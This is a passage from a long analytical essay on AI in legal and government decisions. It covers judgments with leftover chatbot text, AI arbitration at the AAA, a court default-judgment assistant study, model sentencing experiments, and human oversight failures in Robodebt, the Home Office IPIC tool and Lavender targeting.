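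"Misconduct" is less clearly the right word for a first attempt with an unfamiliar tool, because the term usually suggests that someone knew better. The Supreme Court made its declaration before hearing argument on it, and left the consequences open. The facts are also in some doubt. *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (Shrivastava, 2026) reported in May that the Court had asked the Bar Council to set up an expert committee, but said that a litigant had cited the fake rulings. That conflicts with the judge's explanation to the High Court. If a litigant did supply them, the judge's fault was failing to check a party's claims, which courts had to do long before AI.

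In another Indian case, an appeal did not catch the problem. A company tribunal relied on several Supreme Court judgments, and in September 2025 its appeal tribunal repeated some of them when it upheld the decision. According to the legal site RawLaw, the losing side later showed the Supreme Court that several of the judgments were invented or had made-up paragraphs under real case names, and the Court set both decisions aside. The appeal tribunal seems to have trusted the first tribunal's citations. The opposing bank swore that its lawyers had not cited these judgments before the first tribunal.

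Judges can make this mistake without AI. NT+ Diritto's *Copia-incolla in sentenza* describes a 2025 ruling from Patti, in Sicily. The losing party says the judge copied the ruling's reasoning from a website article. The evidence is matching passages and a wrong case reference that appears in both texts. A chatbot makes such borrowing faster. It also makes it harder to prove, because it writes new text each time, leaving no original to compare with the judgment.

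In all these cases, a party to the dispute pointed out the problem. Lawyers check citations because they want to win, and a case that doesn't exist is easy to identify. If all the citations are real, lawyers are much less likely to notice that a judge let a chatbot decide which argument to accept. The known failures are therefore a poor guide to how often judges delegate too much, because they mostly reflect conspicuous errors that a losing party had a reason to check.

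### Where higher courts draw the line

A few judgments have instead revealed the use of a chatbot by including part of its reply. One, from the civil court in Oristano, Sardinia, contained a passage in the middle of its reasoning that translates as "Perfect. I'll build you the reasoning paragraph in the style of a judgment". The reply continued with a promise that the paragraph would fit the approach the user wanted to take.

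The losing company challenged the ruling, but the Court of Appeal in Cagliari rejected the challenge in July 2026. The case became widely known only in October, when a lawyers' association complained about it. In a passage quoted in La Verità's *Giudice usa l'Intelligenza artificiale, il collega lo grazia*, the appeal judges accepted that the judge had evidently used generative AI in drafting, but held that this did not prove he had delegated the interpretation, assessment or decision that the law reserves to him.

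The court's logic was sound, because a judge can decide a case alone and then ask a chatbot to write up the result, as judges in Shenzhen do. The reference to the approach the user wanted suggests that this judge had given the chatbot a direction, although chatbots readily produce such phrases.

A losing party could hardly ever prove that the judge let the chatbot decide, because the evidence is in the judge's chat history and memory, which the party cannot access. If the party must prove delegation, a judge who asked the chatbot who should win would be safe as long as he deleted that part of the reply.

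In L'Unione Sarda's *L'AI indossa la toga*, lawyers in Cagliari disagreed about the ruling. Giovanni Manca, a professor of criminal law, thought the judge had done nothing forbidden, since nothing showed that AI had replaced his own assessment. Matteo Pinna, president of the local bar, objected that a judge shows that he has understood the case by giving his reasons, and that a judge who delegates them won't notice if the reasoning fails. Liu and Li have a similar worry about Shenzhen. On Pinna's view, the appeal court relied on a line between drafting and deciding that is in the wrong place.

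Italian courts have penalised lawyers for careless use of AI, and Dire's *Giustizia, 'assolto' l'uso dell'IA in una sentenza* quotes the secretary general of the lawyers' association calling the Cagliari decision blatantly contradictory. The cases are not exactly alike, because the lawyers had cited rulings that did not exist, whereas press accounts of the Oristano judgment mention only the stray chatbot reply. But a lawyer who left a chatbot's greeting in a court filing would surely have to explain it.

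In February 2026 a tax court in Palermo issued a ruling with a message from an AI assistant left between the facts and the reasons. The assistant reported that it had removed repetitions and that the text was ready to insert in the judgment. Domani's *A Palermo arriva il primo caso italiano* argues that this proves nobody reread the ruling. If the assistant described its work accurately, it had only tidied up an existing text. But a judge who missed this message might also have missed a changed date or a dropped qualification. An appeal court could treat such a message as a reason to examine the whole ruling more closely, without having to decide who wrote the ruling.

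In October 2025, an appeal court in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, annulled a robbery conviction because the trial judge's ruling contained a chatbot's remark that a section was ready to copy and paste. The appeal judges could not tell how much of the reasoning was the trial judge's own, and they ordered a new trial before a different judge.

The Argentine and Italian courts had almost the same evidence but resolved the doubt in opposite ways, perhaps partly because the Argentine case could send a man to prison and the Italian one was civil. Franco Villa, who speaks for Cagliari's criminal lawyers, told L'Unione Sarda that a similar episode in a criminal trial would be even more serious. The Argentine approach protects defendants better, but it makes witnesses testify again over a leftover chatbot remark that may have come from a request to correct the grammar. It also penalises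 only the judges who forget to delete such remarks.

Colombia's Constitutional Court had better evidence because the judge in its case had printed his questions to ChatGPT and its answers in his judgment. He ruled in 2023 that an autistic child's family should not have to pay fees for the child's treatment. One of his questions was whether an autistic child is exempt from fees for therapy, which was very close to what he had to decide.

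In judgment T-323 of 2024, the Constitutional Court found that the judge had not handed over his role to the chatbot, because he had reached and justified his decision before using it. The Court also said that judges should disclose their use of AI, verify what it produces and never let it replace their own reasoning, and it called for national guidelines.

The Colombian test depends on the order of events, which outsiders can rarely establish. Disclosure makes the test easier to apply, because a higher court can at least read what the judge asked. A judge who asks for a clearer version of a paragraph has delegated less than one who asks whether the claimant is right. Disclosure would also have given the courts in Cagliari and Esquel better evidence than a stray sentence. But it relies on honesty, and a judge who expects an annulment or a scandal may not disclose anything.

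Italy's highest court has not settled the matter. TVN24's *Skorzystał ze sztucznej inteligencji. Teraz sprawa trafiła do Sądu Najwyższego* reports that the company in the Oristano case has appealed to it. The parties in a separate dispute from Catania asked the court to rule on the dangers of using AI to draft judgments, but it postponed the question on procedural grounds. Studio Cataldi's *Giustizia e algoritmi* argues that no new remedy is necessary, because misuse inevitably produces defects that the law already covers, such as invented facts, invented precedents or empty reasoning. That is true of the cases that came to light, but existing remedies don't help a party whose judge accepted a chatbot's plausible answer without thinking, since the judgment may contain no visible defect.

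### *Phillips v. Parlade*: can a litigant sue the judge?

In *Phillips v. Parlade* (2026), the plaintiff sued a Nevada state judge in federal court, alleging that she had let AI decide his case without any human judgment. The suit failed, as Tom's Hardware describes in *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*.

American judges are immune from civil lawsuits over their rulings, even if they acted wrongly or maliciously. They can be liable only for an act that is not judicial in nature or for acting with no jurisdiction at all. Phillips claimed both exceptions, arguing that an order no human had thought about was not a judicial act and that total delegation put the judge outside her jurisdiction.

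The federal judge, Gloria Navarro, rejected both arguments. To decide whether an act is judicial, courts ask whether judges normally do it, whether it took place in chambers, whether it concerned a case before the judge and whether the judge was acting in an official capacity. Issuing a decision in a pending case is plainly a judicial act. Phillips did not claim that anything had happened outside chambers, and he cited no legal authority that using AI removes jurisdiction.

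The test for immunity depends on the type of act, regardless of how the judge performed it, so a judge who decided a case by tossing a coin would also be immune. That sounds absurd, but anyone who loses a case can allege that the judge used AI, and if the allegation were enough to defeat immunity, judges would spend much of their time defending lawsuits.

The lawsuit failed even if everything Phillips alleged was true, so Navarro did not decide whether the state judge had used AI or whether a judge may lawfully delegate a decision to it. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who drew attention to the ruling, notes that litigants can still appeal in the state courts or file a disciplinary complaint.

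An appeal can correct a wrong result, but the appeal court normally looks at the judgment and the case file, and neither is likely to show whether the judge or a chatbot did the reasoning. A disciplinary body could question the judge and demand the chat history, but whether it could punish her depends on the local rules. Sanlorenzo explains in *La responsabilità disciplinare del magistrato in caso di indebito ricorso all'intelligenza artificiale* that in Italy a breach of professional ethics is a disciplinary offence only if a statute lists it as one. In the United States, the R Street Institute says that judges face few formal consequences for AI errors, although California's Senate has passed a bill that would forbid them to delegate decisions. Neals and Wingate told Grassley that they had taken appropriate action over the conduct of the intern and the clerk.

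## Arbitration awards drafted by AI, and whether models can judge

In one American form of arbitration, both sides agree at the outset that an AI system will make the first decision. They therefore know about its role, whereas a litigant in court who suspects that a judge left the decision to a chatbot can rarely prove it. Arbitration is a private procedure in which the parties to a dispute let an outsider, the arbitrator, settle it. Courts enforce the award and reopen it only on narrow grounds, so a mistake is harder to correct than one in an ordinary judgment.

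The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit founded in 1926, launched its "AI Arbitrator" on 3 November 2025. According to the AAA's launch statement, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the system was limited to two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide without hearing witnesses. For example, a builder might claim $40,000 for extra work that the owner says he never approved. The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards, according to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026).

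### From consent to signature

The table follows the steps in American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, its current guide to the system.

| Step | The AI system | The people |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | | Both parties opt in |
| Submissions | Summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal sources | Each party corrects the summary of its own papers |
| Case summary | Writes an account of the dispute with a timeline | Both parties comment |
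| Key issues | Lists the issues, then analyses them | The arbitrator edits the list and comments on the analysis |
| Award | Drafts a proposed award | The arbitrator revises and signs it |

According to Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, the builder pays $2,500 to file his claim, and this covers the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. He can point out that the system's summary leaves out an email in which the owner approved the work, but he can't object if the system misreads the contract clause on approvals, because the parties never see its analysis of the key issues or the draft award. Only the arbitrator can catch that mistake, and the article criticizes the AAA for publishing no firm guidance on how deeply she must review the file.

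The guide says that the AI system does not decide cases. But under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the parties consent to the AI Arbitrator making "a preliminary decision in the case", which the human arbitrator then reviews, validates and finalises. Both statements can be true because only the human arbitrator's signature makes the award binding, though a preliminary decision is much more than a summary.

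In the AAA's process, the model proposes the winner and the amount before the arbitrator has committed to a view, whereas in Shenzhen the judge decides who wins before the model writes the reasons. Automation bias and anchoring are therefore both possible. The AAA requires the arbitrator to edit the list of issues before she sees any analysis. This is a sensible precaution because it forces her to look at the dispute early, although identifying the issues is easier than resolving them.

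The software has not always enforced the precaution. In its *Release Notes* of July 2026, the association reported fixing a fault that let arbitrators go on to the sums of money before they had completed the required feedback on key issues. It also listed an unfixed fault, in which a page may wrongly show that the claimant filed no statement of his position. The association deserves credit for publishing this, but the notes don't give the number of cases affected, if any.

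### Claimed savings and actual use

By March 2026 the AI Arbitrator had produced no awards, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The law firm attributes this partly to the requirement that both sides agree to use it, either in their contract or after a dispute begins. An owner who expects to lose has little reason to agree to a faster decision.

The AAA claims that the system resolves cases 20–25% faster and cuts costs by at least 35%. These figures can't come from completed cases, because the association published them in October 2025, before the launch, in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, which attributes them to "early testing". Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* gives another AAA projection, that a typical small case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. The midpoints of those ranges imply a time saving of 44%, about twice the 20–25%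 the AAA claims elsewhere.

Neither figure measures whether the awards will be right. The AAA could at least test the human review by planting legal errors in some drafts and counting how many arbitrators sign those drafts.

The association has widened the system's scope anyway. In mid-May 2026 Quinn Emanuel described it as open only to construction disputes, but it now also takes commercial cases that have two parties and need no witnesses. As of July it handled only claims for money and could not issue binding awards in California. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the AAA expects to move eventually into consumer and employment law. Consent would mean much less there than between two companies that can negotiate over a clause sending their disputes to an AI system, because a new employee may find such a clause deep in a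 contract she has to sign to get the job.

In March, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a related product with no human arbitrator, the "Resolution Simulator", which gives one party a simulated decision based on that party's own submission. The decision is not binding, but the AAA suggests using it to plan negotiations. A builder who uploads only his side of the dispute and wins the simulation may then refuse a fair settlement.

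### Checking debts that nobody disputes

If a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can enter a default judgment for the creditor without a hearing. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff usually have to notice for themselves when a debt is too old or the company suing doesn't own it. They handle as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year and spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements against a file that averages 55 pages.

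Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts. They found a defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as an expired time limit, in 4% of them. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have had to correct first. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests in a random sample, although six had a defect of the most serious kind. The auditors were law students who spent 14 minutes on each case, and three of them voted on each requirement. They sometimes disagreed, so a few of these errors may be debatable, but the court probably still missed many real ones.

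The researchers then worked with the court's judges and lawyers to build an assistant. For each requirement, the software finds the most relevant pages, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, picks out quotes and tables. The software discards any quote it can't locate in the original file. The model then marks the requirement as satisfied or not satisfied and explains why, with links to the highlighted passages.

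The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The table shows how often each arrangement gave the right answer.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment proven and within the time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
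| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

On average, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by 26%. Time savings were largest where students had to search many pages for one fact, presumably because checking a highlighted date takes less time than finding it.

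Students using the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but students working alone tended to get slightly more of those cases right, so the wrong advice misled some people. The gains from correct advice outweighed these losses. Human review added only about one point to the assistant's own accuracy, a difference that was not statistically significant, so the students improved mainly by accepting the assistant's advice.

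The evidence on serious errors is weaker than the averages suggest. When a file had a defect that should have stopped the judgment, students alone rejected it in 8 of 11 reviews and students with the assistant in 9. The result for excessive amounts is more convincing, since students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 and students alone caught 11. Assisted students also rejected many valid files. Their objections to the last payment date were right only 57% of the time, compared with 41% for students alone.

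Worledge and colleagues evaluated a tool they had built themselves, and they acknowledge the evaluation's limits. The students had a checklist and more than twice the time that court staff have. The students also used the assistant for only one session, and the researchers warn that people may come to rely on it too much over weeks or months. They are planning a year-long study in the court itself, which could show whether staff still open the highlighted passages after reviewing hundreds of debts.

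### Posner's judges and Haifa's average

Judging a contested case is very different from checking whether a payment date appears in a file. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested something closer to judging by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, an experiment that earlier researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The task was to decide a fictional appeal in an international war crimes case. The experimenters varied whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

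GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while the judges did the opposite. Students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved like the model. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt GPT-4o to decide more like the judges. They call it a formalist, meaning a judge who only applies the rules.

If an appeal court should follow precedent, the model did better than the judges. But perhaps experienced judges have learned that following a rule sometimes gives a bad result, and the students didn't yet have the experience to know this. We can't tell from the experiment which view is right. The experiment was also small. It used four versions of the file, so if each judge saw one, only about eight judges saw each version.

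*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study listed by the University of Haifa, compared models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families with 123 retired judges, who sentenced defendants in two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' did and were closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges' own sentences were. The study concludes that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

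"Accuracy" here means closeness to that average, which is an easy test for a machine. Suppose three judges impose sentences of 4, 6 and 11 years. The average is 7 years, and their sentences differ from it by 2.7 years on average. A program that prints "8 years" without using the case file differs from it by one year.

A model can beat the judges on this test and still be further from the correct sentence. The study acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence, but argues that a model that beats the judges must be closer to any plausible answer. If the right sentence in the example is 4 years, however, the program is wrong by 4 years and the judges are wrong by an average of 3. The lower spread is a real finding, and it matters to defendants whose sentences would otherwise depend on which judge they got, but it isn't evidence that the sentences are right. Hu and colleagues, mentioned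 earlier, found inconsistency when they had language models act as judges, so even the lower spread may depend on the model and the task.

Newer models may well perform better on all of this. To test them, researchers would still have to define a right answer, as the Los Angeles researchers did for each legal requirement. People already disagree about what the right prison sentence is.

### Should a model give the verdict?

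The best argument for AI verdicts is how poorly the current system serves many people. In roughly three quarters of civil cases in American state courts, at least one person can't afford a lawyer. Smaller companies and people without lawyers make up nearly 40% of the AAA's commercial and construction caseload, according to the association's *Faster. Better. Smarter*. If a builder is owed $8,000 and arbitration would cost him most of it, he will probably drop the claim and get no decision at all. A debtor in Los Angeles gets four minutes of a tired person's attention.

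This is a strong argument for using AI, but I don't think it gets all the way to AI verdicts.

The Los Angeles assistant helped by checking the creditor's claim, and a person could still make the decision. Making verdicts easier to issue would also help whoever sues most. Worledge and colleagues note that debt buyers may use AI to file even more cases. If a court could grant 60,000 default judgments as easily as 30,000, people who don't respond to a lawsuit would lose faster.

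Consistency is the other main attraction. The Colombian asylum applicants' chances in America depended heavily on the judge, and a single model would at least treat them alike. When the Los Angeles researchers swapped defendants' names for ones that suggested a different race or gender, the assistant's accuracy barely changed. But a consistent system also repeats its mistakes. If it misreads the account table that one large debt buyer attaches to every claim, it will make the same error thousands of times, whereas a careless clerk would read some of the tables correctly.

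Defenders of AI can reply that a repeated error is easier to find, and that one correction fixes it everywhere. The court's own errors were scattered through its files, and researchers found them only by rereading 188 files by hand. But this reply holds only if someone keeps rereading files once the AI is in use, and a court that bought the system to save staff time may not keep doing that.

People who want a human judge often say that a losing party deserves reasons from someone who believes them and has to answer for them. The AAA accepts this in principle, since it holds that every award remains the human arbitrator's. But an arbitrator who only skims a draft before signing it gives the losing party little more than someone to blame. Written reasons also don't always reveal why a judge decided as she did. A judge moved by sympathy can write an opinion that mentions only precedent. Researchers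 can rerun a model without the sympathetic details to see whether its answer changes, which nobody can do with a judge who has already read the file. This makes a model easier to test, although there is still nobody to discipline if it fails.

The objection about mercy is harder for defenders of AI judges to answer. Sentencing law often deliberately leaves room for mercy, and sympathy did not affect GPT-4o's decisions even when the researchers prompted it to behave more like the judges. The defenders' best reply is that human mercy is unevenly distributed. It may go to a defendant whose lawyer tells a better story and not to one who mumbles. A legislature could write some grounds for leniency into the rules, and a model could then apply them to everyone. But the model would miss the grounds that nobody had thought to write down, which are the reason judges are left some discretion.

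A system that learns from old decisions may also make it harder for the law to change. Worledge and colleagues cite the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's warning about this and admit that they haven't solved it, even though programmers can add or remove individual requirements in their assistant. Several Los Angeles judges are already considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay, meaning second-hand evidence. If the court used the assistant, someone would also have to rewrite and retest the software to make that change. But staff with four minutes per case could hardly apply a stricter rule, so the time the assistant saves might make the change possible.

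The objection has less force in arbitration, where awards are usually private and don't bind later arbitrators. Courts could also send routine debt cases to a model and keep new legal questions for judges. Someone would still have to recognise a new question in a case that looks routine, and in an undefended case no opposing lawyer would point it out.

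## Welfare debts, immigration cases and military targets

Court staff in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on an undisputed debt. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which billed welfare recipients for supposed overpayments, often no official reviewed the debt. Removing the human reviewer is the most obvious way to weaken human control, but an agency can get a similar result with a reviewer still in place. Campaigners say that Britain's Home Office makes caseworkers do more work to reject a software recommendation than to accept one. An Israeli officer has described approving bombing targets in about 20 seconds each.

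### Robodebt: a year's pay divided by 26

Australia's Department of Human Services developed Robodebt and began a pilot in 2015. The scheme was meant to recover overpayments from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

A person's benefit depended on her earnings in each fortnight, but the scheme worked from tax office figures for a whole year. It divided the year's earnings by 26 and treated the result as her income in every fortnight. As ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* explains, the alleged debt came from the gap between this average and the income she had reported while on benefit. In simplified form:

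- averaged income = earnings in the year ÷ 26
- alleged debt = (benefit paid − benefit due on the averaged income) × fortnights on benefit

In an example with invented figures, a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims no benefit. Then the work stops, and she receives A$550 a fortnight in benefit and truthfully reports no earnings. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in a fortnight.

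| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | – | A$100 |

On paper she now has A$1,000 of income in fortnights when she earned nothing, so she seems to have received A$450 too much each time. Over 13 fortnights that makes an apparent debt of A$5,850, though she owes nothing.

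The formula can also miss a real overpayment. If a man on benefit all year earns A$200 every second fortnight and reports none of it, he is overpaid A$650 under the same rule. His earnings average A$100 a fortnight, so the formula produces no debt.

Averaging is reliable only when earnings are steady. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who reported to the Commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people who don't work standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings. Averaging is even less reliable for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Whiteford warned about the method in 2017, and recalled thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

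Robodebt did not use machine learning, and its central calculation would fit in a spreadsheet. The rule was wrong, so the software could do every sum correctly and still produce a false debt, although TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* blames a faulty algorithm. We can therefore learn little from the scheme about the accuracy of AI, but it is good evidence of what can happen when an agency stops checking.

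Officials used to investigate such mismatches before claiming money back. Robodebt operated with what TRT World calls "little to no human oversight" and left it largely to recipients to disprove their debts. Someone with a bill for 2010–11 might have to find payslips more than five years old from an employer that had since closed.

Having an official click "approve" at the end of the process would not have helped the casual worker. The official would have seen a total for the year and an average, but nothing to show that all the money came in the first six months. Someone would have had to ask for the payslips to catch the error. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Royal Commissioner Catherine Holmes similarly calls averaging "patently unreliable" when officials use it without other evidence.

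### Why Robodebt lasted until 2019

The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from Australia's financial regulator. Tribunals also rejected income averaging in many individual cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes. But each ruling corrected only one person's debt, and the government kept using the formula for everyone else. In November 2019, the year victims brought a class action, the government finally announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income.

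According to iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims*, the Commission found that officials and ministers knowingly persisted with an illegal scheme. It also found that public servants had tried to mislead the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. Automation bias therefore doesn't explain the delay, and a better warning system in the software would have made little difference to people who already knew the scheme was illegal.

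In July 2023, the Commission reported that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" that had traumatised people "on the off-chance they might owe money". Prime Minister Albanese quoted this passage in his statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. TRT World reports that the inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

The scheme affected more than 440,000 people, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. The government settled the class action in 2020, but the victims appealed after the Commission uncovered new evidence. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval. Divided equally, that would be about A$1,080 per person.

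The Independent puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion. Most of that, A$1.76 billion, is debts that the government had no right to collect and later cancelled or refunded. Compensation and costs account for roughly A$660 million. TRT World says the scheme "recovered" the full A$1.76 billion, but that seems to be the amount of debt the scheme raised rather than the money it collected, since the same article says the government agreed in 2020 to repay a little over A$720 million.

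Australia reversed this delegation, at least for income averaging. The Robodebt Royal Commission also wanted to restore human contact elsewhere in the welfare system. For example, it recommended that staff speak to a person before removing a flag that marks them as vulnerable, and that the agency abolish any feature that lets the flag expire automatically. The head of the Australian Council of Social Service told The Independent that the people who designed and authorised Robodebt had still not been held accountable for it.

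### The Home Office tool: extra work to say no

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). Each of its rules selects records that meet certain conditions and recommends what a caseworker should consider next. For example, a rule might select people whose appeals have failed and recommend checking whether they have travel documents. The tool ranks the results by priority, managers can narrow the list, and a caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation.

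The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces freedom of information law, that IPIC "is not trained" and does no profiling, according to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024). If so, IPIC is a set of rules that people wrote, as Robodebt was, even though campaigners call it AI.

The campaign group Privacy International spent a year requesting documents about IPIC. It reports in *Automating the hostile environment* that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The requirement to explain rejections is close to the duty that journalists wrongly attributed to every judge in China.

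The Home Office's description to the ICO confirms that caseworkers can accept or reject the tool's advice, but omits what they have to write in either case. The claim about explanations therefore depends on Privacy International's reading of redacted training guides that the Home Office released. The claim is more credible than a general complaint about rubber-stamping because it describes a specific form on a screen, but Privacy International is campaigning against the tool and has not shown how often caseworkers reject the tool's advice.

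The Home Office replies that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It says a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect a migrant. Accepting a recommendation also doesn't carry it out, because a caseworker still has to enter the action in the main casework system.

That last point somewhat weakens Privacy International's argument, because if entering an action takes longer than writing a rejection, accepting is more work overall. But the caseworker does this extra work to carry out the decision, and it doesn't necessarily make her reconsider the decision.

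The difference in effort could matter over a working day. Suppose a caseworker has 50 recommendations, ten of which are wrong. She needs five minutes to read each file properly and three more to explain each rejection. If she catches all ten errors, the explanations take half an hour, in which she could have read six more files. Reading the files takes far longer, at over four hours. A colleague who accepts every recommendation after a one-minute glance finishes in 50 minutes.

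When the mistake is obvious, such as a recommendation about someone who has died, the three minutes probably won't change her decision. They matter more when she only suspects a mistake. To reject the recommendation, she has to put her suspicion into words that a manager can criticise, but she can accept it without giving a reason. If most caseworkers accept when in doubt, most doubtful cases will go the way the software recommends.

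If caseworkers accept 95% of recommendations partly because they are reluctant to write explanations, Home Office managers could easily mistake the figure for evidence that the rules are excellent. The Home Office says it checks a random sample of data from its rules every year, but this would reveal the problem only if the checkers went back to the original files.

It is reasonable to ask caseworkers why they rejected a recommendation, since their answers help programmers fix bad rules. Requiring a reason for every acceptance as well would probably produce thousands of identical answers. The Home Office could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of acceptances and rejections, and have a second caseworker decide some of the cases without seeing the recommendation. To measure the effect of the explanation box, it could remove the box for a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers and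 see whether they reject more recommendations.

### What does IPIC actually recommend?

Privacy International and the Home Office also disagree about which decisions the tool affects. The training guides refer to recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme, which allows European citizens to stay in Britain if they lived there before Brexit. The Home Office says IPIC only suggests which case a caseworker should take up next, and never recommends whether to grant an application or bail. The Commissioner, who read the blacked-out passages, accepted this.

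Both descriptions may be accurate. A suggestion to review a man's bail conditions next week doesn't tell the caseworker what the conditions should be. But the Home Office says that accepting a recommendation means the proposed immigration action "is appropriate", which goes beyond putting files in order. The order can also matter a great deal to the man, whose case might otherwise have waited a year.

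The records themselves may be wrong. Privacy International says that Home Office systems have listed people with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status in thousands of cases. Even a rule that works perfectly can then recommend the wrong person, and a caseworker can notice the mistake only by looking beyond that record.

The public has learned about IPIC slowly, through freedom of information requests. The ICO's notice concerns a request made in October 2023. The Commissioner had to issue a formal demand before the Home Office answered his investigation, and the ministry released redacted user guides a year after the request. He then allowed it to withhold the rest because people could use the details to avoid enforcement. His ruling is about disclosure and doesn't establish whether caseworkers examine IPIC's recommendations carefully.

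In August 2025 Privacy International filed a complaint with the ICO, arguing that IPIC and a tool for reviewing electronic tagging breach privacy law. Computer Weekly reported that the complaint could lead to a ban on unlawful use of the tools, and that an earlier complaint by the group about GPS tags had succeeded. In 2020, under threat of a lawsuit, the Home Office withdrew an algorithm that sorted visa applications and discriminated between nationalities.

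The Home Office still uses IPIC. In October 2026 the Open Rights Group, another campaign organisation, listed it among the tools in use, according to UA.News' *ORG says UK Home Office secretly uses AI*, which relays a Guardian report. The Home Office responded that AI does not replace human decisions and that it regularly evaluates its tools.

### Lavender: 20 seconds per target

According to *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, the Israeli military used an AI system of that name in Gaza to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible bombing targets. A caseworker who wants to question IPIC can at least open the file, but the investigation describes officers who had neither the time nor any obligation to make a similar check.

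Progressive Hub's *Israel is using AI to direct its bombing terror campaign*, which republished the findings, attributes them to six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks. Commanders gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists without checking the raw intelligence or why it had chosen someone.

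In Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one officer describes the human role as often only a "rubber stamp". He said he normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. At that rate, one officer working eight-hour days could approve all 37,000 names in 26 days.

The army reportedly knew that about 10% of the people on the list were wrongly included. According to Abraham, intelligence staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, and commanders approved wide use of the system once it reached 90% accuracy. If the same error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it had little or no connection to armed groups. The military did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so this figure is not an estimate of wrongful deaths. The error rate depends on whom the army counted as a militant.

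Checking whether a target is male catches very few of these errors. If ten names in every hundred are wrong and nine of those ten belong to men, the check removes one and misses nine. To find the other nine, an officer would have to ask why the system had chosen each name, which would take far longer than 20 seconds.

Common Dreams quotes another officer, B., who said that a person had to verify the target "for just a few seconds". He recalled that he and his colleagues made more checks at first, before they came to rely on the system. That resembles automation complacency, but it is one man's recollection. He was also following orders that allowed the shorter check, so an officer who wanted to check each name for much longer would have needed his commander's permission more than better training.

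Speed seems to have been part of the purpose. According to Abraham, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, wrote a 2021 book that called people a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Removing that bottleneck is attractive to an army with more bombs than targets. But a system that produces ten times as many targets as analysts could will also make ten times as many mistakes at the same error rate. Comparing Lavender's 10% error rate with that of analysts working alone would therefore leave out much of the harm.

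### The military's denial

The Israeli military rejects this account, saying that the computer's data is only advisory and that people still make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). This doesn't contradict the claim about 20 seconds, because an officer who approves a target that quickly has still formally made the decision. The military also said at the time that it does not use AI to identify militants, and described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources. That denial is harder to reconcile with the investigation.

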